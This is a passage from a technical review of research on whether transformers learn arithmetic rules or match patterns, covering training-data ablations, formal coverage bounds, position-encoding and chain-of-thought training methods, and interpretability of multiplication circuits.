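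Correct steps do not guarantee a correct answer either. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that a small Llama model fine-tuned on correct steps wrote correct steps and then a wrong answer in about 5% to 95% of samples, depending on the dataset.

Reasoning models call for caution because of how some are trained. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) points out that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero rewarded correct solutions regardless of the content of the steps. Such training directly reinforces steps that tend to precede a right answer, whether or not they are valid.

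Even so, a model may rely on what it has written. Dalton (2026) tested this in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* using Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. While the model worked through an addition in writing, Dalton blocked its attention to selected lines and recorded how often the digit in the relevant column changed.

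Blocking only the line that applied a carry did little more harm than blocking a random line. Also blocking the previous line, where the model had worked out the carry, did significantly more harm than blocking a random pair of lines. This result holds for the final version, which had gone through reinforcement learning, but the difference was uncertain for an earlier version. The model could apparently recover the carry if either line remained visible.

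Dalton also had each version finish calculations that another version had written. All versions were more accurate with the final version's chain of thought than with those from earlier stages. The written steps therefore contained something useful to every version. The blocking disturbed other digits as well as the carry. The analysis also excluded cases in which the model never stopped generating text.

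Whether written steps matter seems to depend on the model, the task and the training. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could show only a correlation between GPT-3's scratchpads and its answers.

### Removing examples from the training data

A more direct test for pattern matching is to remove particular examples from the training data and see which test problems the model then fails. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this for simple arithmetic in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. They say a model reasons from cases if it needs similar examples to solve a problem, and from rules if it still succeeds without them.

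Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they chose the training problems at random, the model correctly answered every sum left out of training. They then trained on all sums except the 441 in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. This training set was larger than the random one, with over 95% of all sums, and still included every number.

The model solved sums near the edge of the missing block but failed in the middle. Hu and colleagues call this region of failure a hole. Holes appeared wherever they placed the block, and also in modular addition, addition in base nine and a simple linear formula. Larger models, up to Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, had holes too, as did models tested on numbers up to 500. With a block only ten numbers wide, GPT-2 had no hole, presumably because every missing sum had a close neighbour in the training data.

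This is much stronger evidence than a correlation with frequency, because the problems in the block stayed the same and only the training data changed. Its one weakness is that GPT-2's tokenizer normally turns a two-digit number into a single token, so the model's input did not show that 47 consists of a 4 and a 7. That makes the rule of column addition much harder to learn.

Training with scratchpads, which add the digits one column at a time, changed which sums the model got wrong. The model now solved 42 + 43 but failed on 47 + 48, which needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. The model had never seen that step. It could learn 4 + 4 from the units columns of other sums, but a units column never receives a carry, and every sum with a 4 in both tens places had been left out of training. It failed on 57 + 58 for a similar reason. In general, the model succeeded if every step had occurred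 in training and failed otherwise.

Hu and colleagues see this as agreement with the 2023 study and conclude that scratchpads do not lead to rule-based reasoning. Their definition of such reasoning allows a milder reading of the result. They accept that it depends on some memorized facts, such as one-digit sums, and require only that these facts be finite in number and easy for a training set to cover. Adding two digits, with or without a carry, takes 200 such facts. A model that knows most of them and combines them correctly comes close to following the rule, although a person who knows that 4 + 4 = 8 would not need a separate example to work out 4 + 4 + 1.

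Longer numbers are a harder test of whether a model has learned the rule, since the same 200 facts are enough to add numbers of any length. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with scratchpads on numbers of up to five digits, and it got fewer than 40% of nine-digit sums right. They then put a short program for column addition into each prompt and trained the model to quote the line it was applying at every step, which raised accuracy on nine-digit sums to 91.1%. Most of the earlier errors on longer numbers were therefore due to the form of the training examples rather than an inability to apply the rule. In the remaining errors, the models chose the right line of the program but carried it out wrongly, for instance by deleting two digits from a list instead of one.

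### A formal definition of pattern matching

Hu and colleagues judged by eye which examples are similar, and the 2023 study counted repeated pieces but did not specify how many repetitions a pattern matcher would need. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define pattern matching precisely enough to predict which new problems a pattern matcher can solve.

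They begin with a task that combines two operations. The input consists of three tokens, and the output is

`t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)`

The function f₁ turns the first two tokens into an intermediate value, and f₂ combines this value with the third token. Both functions are random lookup tables, so they have no arithmetic or other regularity to discover. The learner receives only complete inputs and outputs, never the intermediate value.

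Suppose that A B E and C D E both give P in the training data. This suggests that the pairs A B and C D are interchangeable, since they lead to the same result in the same context. If A B F gives Q in the training data, a learner can predict Q for C D F without having seen it. The prediction is safer if A B and C D lead to the same results in many other contexts.

Chang and colleagues call two input fragments functionally k-equivalent if both appear in at least k of the same contexts in the training data and lead to the same output in every shared context. The k-coverage of a training set contains all the inputs that a learner can reach from a training example by swapping such fragments, repeatedly if necessary. In their account, pattern matching is generalization through these swaps, so it cannot extend beyond the k-coverage.

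Coverage is a stricter standard than the one in the 2023 study, under which a problem is familiar if all its partial computations occurred in training. Two fragments may both occur in training but never in the same context, and the training data then provides no evidence for a pattern matcher that they are interchangeable.

To test the account, Chang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model from scratch with 50 different tokens and 10,000 examples. For each test problem, they determined the largest k at which it was covered. The model learned problems with strong evidence quickly and those with weak evidence slowly or not at all. On problems outside the coverage, its accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, however long it trained. One shared context was enough in principle, and 5,000 examples would have supplied it for every test problem built from familiar steps, but the model needed about 20,000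 examples to solve them all.

They also proved how much data a pattern matcher needs. If there are n different tokens and the learner requires k shared contexts, the number of training examples N that it needs for all such problems grows roughly as

`N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)`

The formula holds for large n and leaves out slowly growing logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as k increases. For k of 2 or more, the researchers also proved that noticeably fewer examples are not enough for some tasks of this kind.

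In experiments, the exponent was 2.26, within the predicted range, so doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as many examples. A task with three operations in a row had a higher exponent, 2.58. Neither exponent changed noticeably when the researchers increased the model from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Mamba, which has a different architecture, also had an exponent within the predicted range on the two-step task. Enlarging a model that depends on such evidence therefore does not make up for a lack of data.

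Pattern matching worked especially poorly when one input affected the output in two ways, as in another task where the second token entered both f₁ and f₂. In that task, two pairs with the same intermediate value are interchangeable only if they also share the second token, so the evidence splits into many small groups. The model failed to master the task even when it had seen nearly all the possible combinations of familiar steps. After extremely long training it reached 96%, but it still represented the same intermediate value differently depending on the second token.

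Long multiplication has a similar structure, because every digit takes part in several one-digit products. This may be one reason it is so hard for models to learn from answers alone. However, Chang and colleagues did not test multiplication, and multiplication tables are not random.

Training the models to write the intermediate value before the answer greatly reduced the number of examples they needed. For the task with three operations, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Written steps split one long chain into several short ones, so the model needs fewer examples to learn which fragments are interchangeable. Writing the steps helped less when an input affected the answer in two ways, and the model still did not reach perfect accuracy in that case.

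These limits apply to learners that have no other way to generalize. Chang and colleagues describe two other ways, which their random tables deliberately rule out. A learner can use a general property of an operation, for example that 3 × 8 and 8 × 3 are equal, or it can recognize that the same operation occurs at several places in a computation. Both are possible in arithmetic. A model that used the second could multiply longer numbers by repeating operations it has already learned, which GPT-3 failed to do.

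### Recovering a rule that was never shown

The formal account allows for a counterexample, a transformer that gives correct answers where similarity to the training data leads to wrong ones. Gray (2026) constructed one in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, using rows of zeros and ones that change step by step. In the main experiment, a cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form only eight patterns, and Gray withheld the correct result for one of them throughout training.

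Changing a single cell always switches the count between odd and even, so every close neighbour of the missing pattern has the opposite result. Gray proved that several standard methods based on similarity must get the missing pattern wrong. But the training data contained indirect evidence about it, because the model had to predict several steps in a row. A wrong value for the missing pattern led to wrong predictions at later steps, which did count in training.

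A two-layer transformer could work out the missing result from this clue, but not reliably. It succeeded in 8 of 80 short training runs and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns that had failed at first. It never succeeded in a comparable task where it had to predict only one step, which removed the clue. In a second experiment, a small transformer learned from chains of two operations on whole numbers and wrote out the steps one token at a time. It solved some problems that combined two operations never paired in training, and did better than methods based on similarity. Leaving out the intermediate steps roughly halved its accuracy.

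Gray presents this as evidence against linearized subgraph matching, since the training data contained no example of the missing pattern's result for the model to match. It refutes the strongest form of the idea, that transformers can only recombine what they have seen, but Dziri and colleagues mostly made a narrower claim about how the language models they tested arrived at their answers. Gray's networks were tiny, and in the main experiment their training differed from ordinary next-token prediction because errors at later steps directly corrected earlier predictions. The result proves that a transformer can find a rule from indirect evidence, but not that GPT-3 or GPT-4 did so when they multiplied.

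## Training methods that do produce multiplication and longer compositions

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 with the usual digit order and the standard next-token objective, and they could not change the network. Other researchers have since trained smaller transformers with different text formats, position signals, curricula and rewards. If a transformer succeeds at a task after such a change, the architecture alone cannot have caused the earlier failure.

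Length generalization means solving problems longer than those in the training data, whereas success at a fixed length only requires solving new problems of the same sizes. GPT-3 achieved only fixed-length success. Some of the best-known later results also show only fixed-length success, although with much longer numbers.

### Writing the lowest digit first

The usual digit order makes carries hard to predict, as the errors in long sums suggested. In 653 + 49 = 702, the model must work out whether the hundreds column receives a carry before it can write the 7. The tens column adds up to 9, so it passes on a carry only if it receives one from the units. Replacing 49 with 46 removes that carry and changes the answer to 699. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last digit of the input, and a longer run of columns that add up to 9 would put more digits between the two.

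Reversing the answer to 207 removes the difficulty. The model starts with 3 + 9 = 12 and writes 2. In the tens column, 5, 4 and the carry make 10, so it writes 0. In the hundreds column, 6 and the carry make 7. The text never shows the carry, but *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can recover it from the digit it has just written. Since 5 and 4 make 9, a 0 in the tens column means a carry came in and another goes out. The paper credits the reversed format to Nayoung Lee and others, who found that it raised accuracy and reduced the number of examples a model needs.

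Writing numbers with the lowest digit first is often not enough by itself. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) report in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* that standard transformers had trouble learning to add long numbers even with this format and several million examples.

Reversing the digits helps even less with multiplication. Bai and colleagues wrote both factors and the product with the lowest digit first and trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. With standard training, it got about 81% of the individual digits right but only about 1% of the whole products, and a twelve-layer model did no better. Reversal lets the model work through the carries in order, but it does not help the model find which pairs of digits to multiply for each middle column.

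### Position signals that line up the digits

Designers usually encode token order in a transformer by adding a position vector to each token. These vectors typically represent the token's distance from the start of the text, so the units digits of two numbers have unrelated positions that change with the numbers' lengths. The model has to learn which digits belong in the same column. McLeish and colleagues suspected that this was a bigger obstacle than the addition itself.

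Abacus embeddings encode each digit's position, counted from the start of its number. With the lowest digit first, every units digit gets position 1, every tens digit position 2, and so on. During training, the count starts from a random value between 1 and 100, so short numbers also train the position vectors used for longer numbers.

McLeish and colleagues trained small transformers for a day on a single graphics processor to add numbers with up to 20 digits. The best models reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums and still worked at 120 digits, which is six times the training length; the previous record was two and a half times. Across test sums longer than those in training, up to 100 digits, accuracy was 92.9% with a standard architecture and 99.1% when the network also reused its layers and received the input again during processing.

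Cho and colleagues developed a similar method independently. Their position coupling gives the same position number to all digits of the same place value, in both inputs and in the answer. In 653 + 049, the 3 and the 9 share a number with the last digit of the sum, the 5 and the 4 share the next, and so on. Training on longer sums extended the range in which the median accuracy over several runs stayed above 95%:

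| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers added reliably |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits, the longest tested |

These are clear cases of length generalization, and a one-layer network was enough. Cho and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer with no position signal must start its answer the same way for 12 + 34 and 21 + 43, because both contain the same tokens. Such a network could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums right. The proof does not apply to deeper networks, which can infer some information about order without a position signal.

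The results for multiplication are more limited. McLeish and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy for factors of up to 15 digits, but the training data included all of those sizes. Cho and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by two-digit numbers, and models with at least two layers could then multiply longer numbers by two-digit numbers. A sequel, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), extends the method to multiplication in which both factors vary in length and to sums of several numbers. For 57 + 48 + 96, the model writes the running totals 57, 105 and 201 with their digits reversed, and separate position signals mark each digit's place value and the number it belongs to.

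Both methods build part of the solution into the input by lining up the digits, as pupils learn to do in column addition. This help does not always carry over to other tasks. McLeish and colleagues also trained models to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. Compared with a general-purpose position scheme, Abacus embeddings raised accuracy from 55% to 69% on numbers of up to 30 digits, but lowered it from 21% to 10% on lists of up to 30 numbers. Cho and colleagues restricted their method to tasks with a known structure and left tasks such as ordinary language for later work.

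### Implicit chain of thought

Written steps store intermediate results, and during training they also show a model how to get from the question to the answer. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) try to keep the second benefit without needing the steps during use. They first train a model to write all the steps, then gradually delete them as training continues, so that the model has to do more and more of the calculation internally.

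The product 12 × 34 = 408 illustrates the method. The steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. With all digits reversed, the training text contains the question 21 × 43, the steps 84 + 063 and the answer 804. Training then goes through these stages:

| Stage | Steps in the training text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
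| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At each stage the model can already solve the problem with slightly more of the steps written out, so it has little new to learn. The steps for multiplying two nine-digit numbers take 246 tokens. Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens per pass through the training data, so removing all of them takes about 31 passes.

The model was GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019 and has 117 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. The table shows how often it correctly multiplied two numbers of equal length.

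| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps kept | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The last row shows that a twelve-layer transformer can learn to multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps. The same network did not learn to do this even for four-digit numbers when trained on answers in the standard way, so the difference comes from the training method.

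The 2023 scratchpads added all the partial products in a single line, whereas the steps in the middle row include running totals, so no addition involves more than two numbers. In an example from Bai and colleagues in the same format, 8,331 × 5,015, the partial products 41,655 and 83,310 are followed by their total, 124,965, before the next partial product. The better format probably contributed to the perfect scores, but it may not be the only reason for them, because GPT-2 Small was also trained on 808,000 examples of each size.

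Deng and colleagues trained a separate model for each size, on numbers with exactly that many digits, so all these scores are for lengths seen in training. They did not test whether the nine-digit model could multiply ten-digit numbers. The method also reached a limit at eleven digits, where GPT-2 Small still got over 70% of the products right with some of the steps removed, but could not manage with all of them removed.

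Training was also sensitive to the random seed and to how steps were deleted. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed. Deleting 16 tokens per pass instead of eight made a seven-digit run fail. Deleting steps from the end instead of the beginning worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that this leaves the model too few positions between the remaining steps and the answer to do the work of the deleted steps.

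Bai and colleagues trained their two-layer model without written steps by having it predict an extra number for each digit of the product, the total of that digit's column including the carry. In the earlier example of 48 × 39, the total for the tens column is 24 + 36 + 7 = 67. With this extra target, the model got 99% of four-digit products right, compared with 100% for the same network trained by implicit chain of thought. The target specifies which quantity to compute, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it suits only this task. This method, too, has been tested only at a fixed length.

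### Learning from self-made examples

A curriculum can also teach a model to solve larger problems than any it was originally given answers to. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) observe in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* that a model trained on numbers of up to n digits often solves some problems with n + 1 digits. They collect the model's answers to these slightly harder problems, add them to the training data, train the model further, and repeat with still longer numbers.

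The model was a transformer with 14 million parameters and no position vectors. For addition with the lowest digit first, it first trained on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits. In each later round, it generated 50,000 examples one digit longer and trained on those too. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had given it correct answers for the longer sums or checked the ones it generated.

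Addition in the usual digit order was harder. Starting from ten digits, the process collapsed after a few rounds because the model trained on its own mistakes. Wrong answers were often too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded any that were much shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits. Reversing the digits therefore makes long addition easier to learn but is not necessary.

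For multiplication, the model received full written steps with running totals for factors of up to five digits. Each later round lengthened only one factor by one digit, because going directly from five-by-five to six-by-six digits worked badly. Without filters, accuracy on six-digit products was 13.7% after seven rounds, and many of the wrong answers left out a step.

Lee and colleagues also filtered the data by training five copies of the model with different random seeds and keeping only the answers that at least four copies agreed on. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the copies averaged 31% accuracy, but the answers that passed the vote were 93.3% accurate. With both filters, the models multiplied nine-digit numbers almost perfectly after 31 rounds. With a faster schedule, they multiplied ten-digit numbers perfectly after 19 rounds.

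This differs from strict length generalization because the final model has trained on ten-digit products, even if the answers were its own. The model generalizes in small steps, from one size to the next. The result still weakens the explanation that transformers can only recombine supplied examples, since the models themselves generated the information about longer products. The researchers contributed the order of difficulty, the filters and the format of the steps.

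The same approach worked for finding the shortest path through a maze. The model began with correct solutions of up to nine moves and reached paths of 30 moves when three copies voted. Without the vote, errors accumulated and the process failed.

A curriculum can also begin with the parts of a task instead of small versions of the whole. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on four skills: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, picking out a digit by its position and attaching a digit to the left of a number. They then trained it on complete multiplications that combine these skills, worked through in words. They report that this training significantly improves a model's ability to carry out an algorithm and to generalize.

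### Multiplication on a grid

The experiments so far kept the text as a single line of tokens. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that this layout makes multiplication look harder than it is, because a digit of the product can depend on digits far away in the line. Long multiplication on paper puts the numbers that are combined next to each other.

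Wei places two binary numbers along the sides of a grid and fills each cell with the product of its row digit and column digit. At each step, values outside the first column move one cell down and one cell towards that column. This brings together all the products with the same place value. Cells in the first column keep the remainder after division by 2 and pass the carry down.

For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, all four products are 1. The first column changes like this, with the lowest digit on the left:

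| Step | First column |
|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

The last row is 1001 in binary, or 9. Each cell needed only values from neighbouring cells. A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells all repeatedly apply the same local rule, and Wei trained a neural network with 321 parameters to serve as the rule. Training used numbers of two to six bits and converged in about 15 seconds. The network then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,230 decimal digits, without an error in any test. The largest sizes had 50 test problems each.

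This is by far the greatest length generalization in multiplication among these experiments, but the network received a great deal of help. The grid already contained all the one-digit products in the right arrangement. Training supplied the correct next state for random intermediate states, and a special input signal indicated whether each value was odd or even. After each step, the software rounded all values to whole numbers, so small errors could not build up. The network had to learn only how to move values and carry, and only in binary.

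Wei gave the same grids to small transformers with 6,625 parameters. They learned to predict the next step perfectly, but when they applied the step repeatedly to larger problems, their accuracy fell to zero. Adding position signals did not help. Wei attributes the failure to attention, which spreads its weight over all the cells and so behaves differently when the grid grows. But the larger tests increased both the grid size and the number of repetitions, so they do not show which caused the failure.

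The study partly supports both sides of the debate. Multiplication does not require a large network, but a network that performs single steps perfectly on small examples may still fail when it repeats them. The successful network was not a transformer, and the transformers that failed were tiny and did not write text token by token, so the study provides little evidence about whether a large language model can carry out long multiplication in writing.

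### Reinforcement learning and composition

Much of reasoning models' ability comes from reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This doesn't require people to write out the solution steps. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to combine skills or only makes it more reliable at combinations it could already manage.

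*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the question using operations on five kinds of data structure, including lists and search trees. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to give [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might then delete the item at position 0, giving [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3].

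He et al. trained one version of Qwen3-4B only on single operations and another only on sequences of operations, for the same number of steps. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but transferred poorly to sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on both. They found the same asymmetry when the sequences mixed insertions with deletions, and in models from the OLMo and Llama families.

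The comparison is slightly uneven because a sequence contains several operations and so gives more practice per example. The extra practice is unlikely to explain the whole difference, however, given the results on another task, building a segment tree. A segment tree stores summaries of ever larger parts of a list, and to build one the model has to split the list, process the parts and merge the results. All the models were almost perfect at the individual operations. On the complete task, though, the accuracy of the model trained on single operations quickly fell to near zero as the lists grew. The model trained on complete trees did much better, but its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

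He and colleagues suggest that sequences lead to situations that single-operation training rarely covers. They prove that the chance of failure on a sequence is at most the error rate on single operations multiplied by a factor that depends on how well training covers those situations. This factor is at least the number of steps. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the bound is 20% even if coverage is ideal.

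Researchers also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on step-by-step solutions generated by a program. Both models trained on problems of length 5 to 10, where length means the size of the data structure and the number of operations. The supervised model did well in that range, but its accuracy fell steeply on longer problems, up to length 30. The reinforcement learning model's accuracy held up better. The supervised model's decline resembles GPT-3's failure after training on scratchpads, and the contrast between the two methods suggests that imitating fixed solutions was part of the problem. However, this is one comparison with one set of templates, and the reinforcement learning began with a model that could already reason in writing. The gains were modest when tasks required skills absent from training.

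Dziri and other colleagues returned to the question in two studies from 2025. *OMEGA* tests three kinds of generalization in mathematics: harder problems of a familiar type, problems that combine separately learned skills, and problems that need a new strategy. Reinforcement learning strongly improved performance on individual skills, but it helped little with combining them and hardly at all with problems that needed a new strategy. This agrees with the poor transfer from single operations to sequences.

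*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) is more favourable to reinforcement learning. It introduces DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems that includes families the original model failed to solve even in many attempts. After a long period of training with almost no reward, the models suddenly rose to near-perfect accuracy. This jump occurred on the kinds of problems the models were practising, unlike the late jump that Dziri and colleagues had looked for in GPT-3. It is evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability, but it does not by itself show length generalization.

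Two further studies conflict on whether a model needs examples of composition before reinforcement learning starts. According to He and colleagues, Lifan Yuan and others showed in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to nest functions that transform strings, using the output of one as the input of the next. Already knowing the individual functions was enough for the model to learn this.

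*Select and Improve* (2026) reached a different result with chains of algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan's result. The results may differ because the starting models differed in how often they composed two steps correctly by chance, since reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until some attempts succeed.

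### How much help the methods needed

The table compares the main successes by the problem sizes for which researchers supplied correct answers, the sizes the models mastered, and the task-specific help the models received.

| Method and task | Sizes with supplied answers | Sizes mastered | Task-specific help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus embeddings, addition | up to 20 digits | about 100 digits | lowest digit first, positions by place value |
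| Position coupling, addition | up to 30 digits | 200 digits | the same, plus padding with zeros |
| Implicit chain of thought, multiplication | 9 digits | 9 digits | written steps and a schedule for removing them |
| Column totals, multiplication | 4 digits | 4 digits | the correct total for every column |
| Self-improvement, multiplication | up to 5 digits | 10 digits | written steps, gradual lengthening, filters |
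| Cellular automaton, binary multiplication | up to 6 bits | 4,096 bits | a grid of one-digit products, correct next states |

Most of these methods either make the next step depend on a few values that the network can easily find, or specify during training which intermediate values it should compute. The data-structure study did neither, because it rewarded only the final answer. But it used a pretrained model that could already write out its reasoning, and accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

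These successes show that transformers can learn multiplication, and that GPT-3 probably didn't fail merely because it had too few examples. The form of the examples and the training signal mattered a great deal. However, none of these methods enabled a model to multiply longer numbers after training on ordinary questions and answers alone, which was the task Dziri and colleagues first gave GPT-3.

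## What is found inside networks that multiply or add

Dziri and colleagues examined the models' outputs, which often fitted more than one explanation. They could not see the activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. Researchers who train their own networks or work with open models can read the activations, change them and see how this affects the answer.

### One network, two training methods

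Bai and colleagues looked inside two copies of their two-layer transformer. One solved about 1% of four-digit products after ordinary training, and the other solved all of them after training by implicit chain of thought. The architecture and the problems were the same, so the difference in accuracy must come from the training. Each layer has four attention heads, which copy information from some positions in the text to others.

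To see what the successful copy had learned, the researchers first worked out what a network needs to know to write each digit. They number the digits of the factors a and b from the right, starting at 0. Every product aᵢ × bⱼ belongs to column i + j. The column total including the carry, or running value, is then:

`running value(k) = sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k, plus carry(k − 1)`

The last digit of the running value is the digit to write, and the rest is the next carry. For 372 × 845, the columns work out as follows:

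| Column | One-digit products | Carry in | Running value | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 5 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 43 | 1 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 5 + 7 × 4 + 2 × 8 = 59 | 4 | 63 | 3 | 6 |
| Thousands | 3 × 4 + 7 × 8 = 68 | 6 | 74 | 4 | 7 |
| Ten thousands | 3 × 8 = 24 | 7 | 31 | 1 | 3 |
| Hundred thousands | none | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The answer is 314,340. Each running value contains everything the later columns need from the earlier ones. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands digit of the answer depends on ten of the sixteen one-digit products, four directly and six through the carry. The network has to combine digits scattered across the question to compute it, which Bai and colleagues call a long-range dependency.

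They tested for it in two ways. They first replaced one digit of the question with a random digit and measured how much the network's scores for each digit of the answer changed. Changing the hundreds digit of a factor should affect the product's digits from the hundreds up, but not its units or tens. The successful network showed this pattern. In the other network, the low digits of the factors did not influence the middle digits of the product as they should have.

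The second test used linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations with the weights fitted to predict a chosen quantity. If a probe predicts well on new problems, the activations contain that quantity in an easily readable form. Probes for the running value were far more accurate in the successful network. Probes cannot show that a network uses this information, but the first test makes this likely because it measured effects on the answer itself.

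### How the network stores and retrieves digit products

The successful network has two layers. At many positions in the text, a head in the first layer attends to just two digits, one from each factor, and stores information about the pair at that position. When the network writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs for that digit's column.

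When the network multiplies two four-digit numbers that end in 372 and 845, it needs the digit pairs 3 and 5, 7 and 4, and 2 and 8 to write the hundreds digit of the product. It has stored the first pair at the position of the 5 and the other two at the position of the 8. Second-layer heads read both positions, along with a later one that holds the pairs needed for the carry, 7 and 5, and 2 and 4. Bai and colleagues found similar routes for every digit of the answer. The University of Chicago's plain-language account, *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, compares the arrangement to a filing system.

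A first-layer head produces a weighted blend of two digit vectors. The set of all such blends is a Minkowski sum, formed by adding each member of one set to each member of another. A blend identifies the pair of digits, and later parts of the network can use it to look up or compute their product. Bai and colleagues describe their analysis as partial, and they explain how the network routes the digits better than how it multiplies them.

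Bai and colleagues also plotted the activations of the successful network's last layer in three dimensions and found that the ten digits formed a prism with a pentagon at each end. The even digits sit at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of the other, with each digit across from the one that differs from it by five. Features that repeat every two and every five digits produce this shape, and they suit a calculation in which 9 is followed by 0 and a carry. The failed network showed no obvious pattern.

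Six periodic patterns, one of them constant, account for a median of 99% of the variation across digits in the last layer and 84% in the vectors that represent the input digits. Six patterns would account for about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers, so the result is very strong for the last layer and more modest for the input. The paper also reports a perfect fit when all the periodic patterns for ten digits are used, but those patterns can fit any ten numbers perfectly.

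### Why ordinary training stalls on the middle digits

During ordinary training, the network quickly learned the units, tens and highest digits of the eight-digit product, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. Its accuracy stopped improving after 13 passes through the data and was no better after 60.

The outer digits depend on little of the question, which also made them easy for the models of 2023. For a middle digit, a network gains almost nothing from taking a few more of the products into account, because any product it still leaves out can change the last digit of the column total to almost any value. Training adjusts parameters in small steps that each reduce the error a little, so it gets little useful signal until the network takes most of the products into account. This explanation fits the near-zero relative information gain that pairs of input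 digits have for the inner digits. It also fits the training records, which show that once the network had learned the outer digits, nearly all of the remaining error came from the middle ones and did not fall. Bai and colleagues call this a local optimum, a state that no small change improves.

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, observed a similar learning order in transformers with about ten million parameters. When trained to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a one-digit number, the networks learned the units digit early and then the remaining digits from the highest down. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also reports that transformers learn the digits of such products semi-independently.

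In sums of four numbers, Zhao and colleagues' networks learned the highest digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. When the researchers replaced the highest digit of the training answers with a random one, the networks also failed to learn the lower digits. The researchers conclude that training first fits the easiest statistical relations between question and answer, and that these determine what the network can learn next. Pupils learning column addition start from the units because the procedure does, but nothing in training favours that order.

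The middle digits stalled in the same way in a larger network with twelve layers. Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning, which suggests that much larger networks can overcome the problem, though perhaps not to full accuracy. The evidence therefore doesn't support the University of Chicago account's claim that networks stay stuck however long they train or however large they are. The same account attributes the failure to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results, but the network that succeeded had the same architecture as the one that failed.

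If the missing links were the problem, then training that creates them should solve it. This was the reason for the extra training target that Bai and colleagues gave the network. They attached a linear readout for the running values to two second-layer heads, and the network minimized a combined error:

`total error = error on the answer + λ × error on the running values`

The constant λ sets the weight of the extra term. Adding this term raised the two-layer network's accuracy to 99%. The network learned the outer digits first, as before, but then worked inwards and learned the hundred-thousands digit last. It developed similar routes for storing and retrieving pairs, along with a head that attends to all the digits a column needs at once.

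The repair is the best evidence for the diagnosis because it changed the suspected cause and removed the failure. However, the extra term gives the network eight correct intermediate results per problem, so it still shows the work, though not as text. The diagnosis also applies only to digits written in a single line, the layout that Wei blames for the long-range dependency.

### Addition in a single pass

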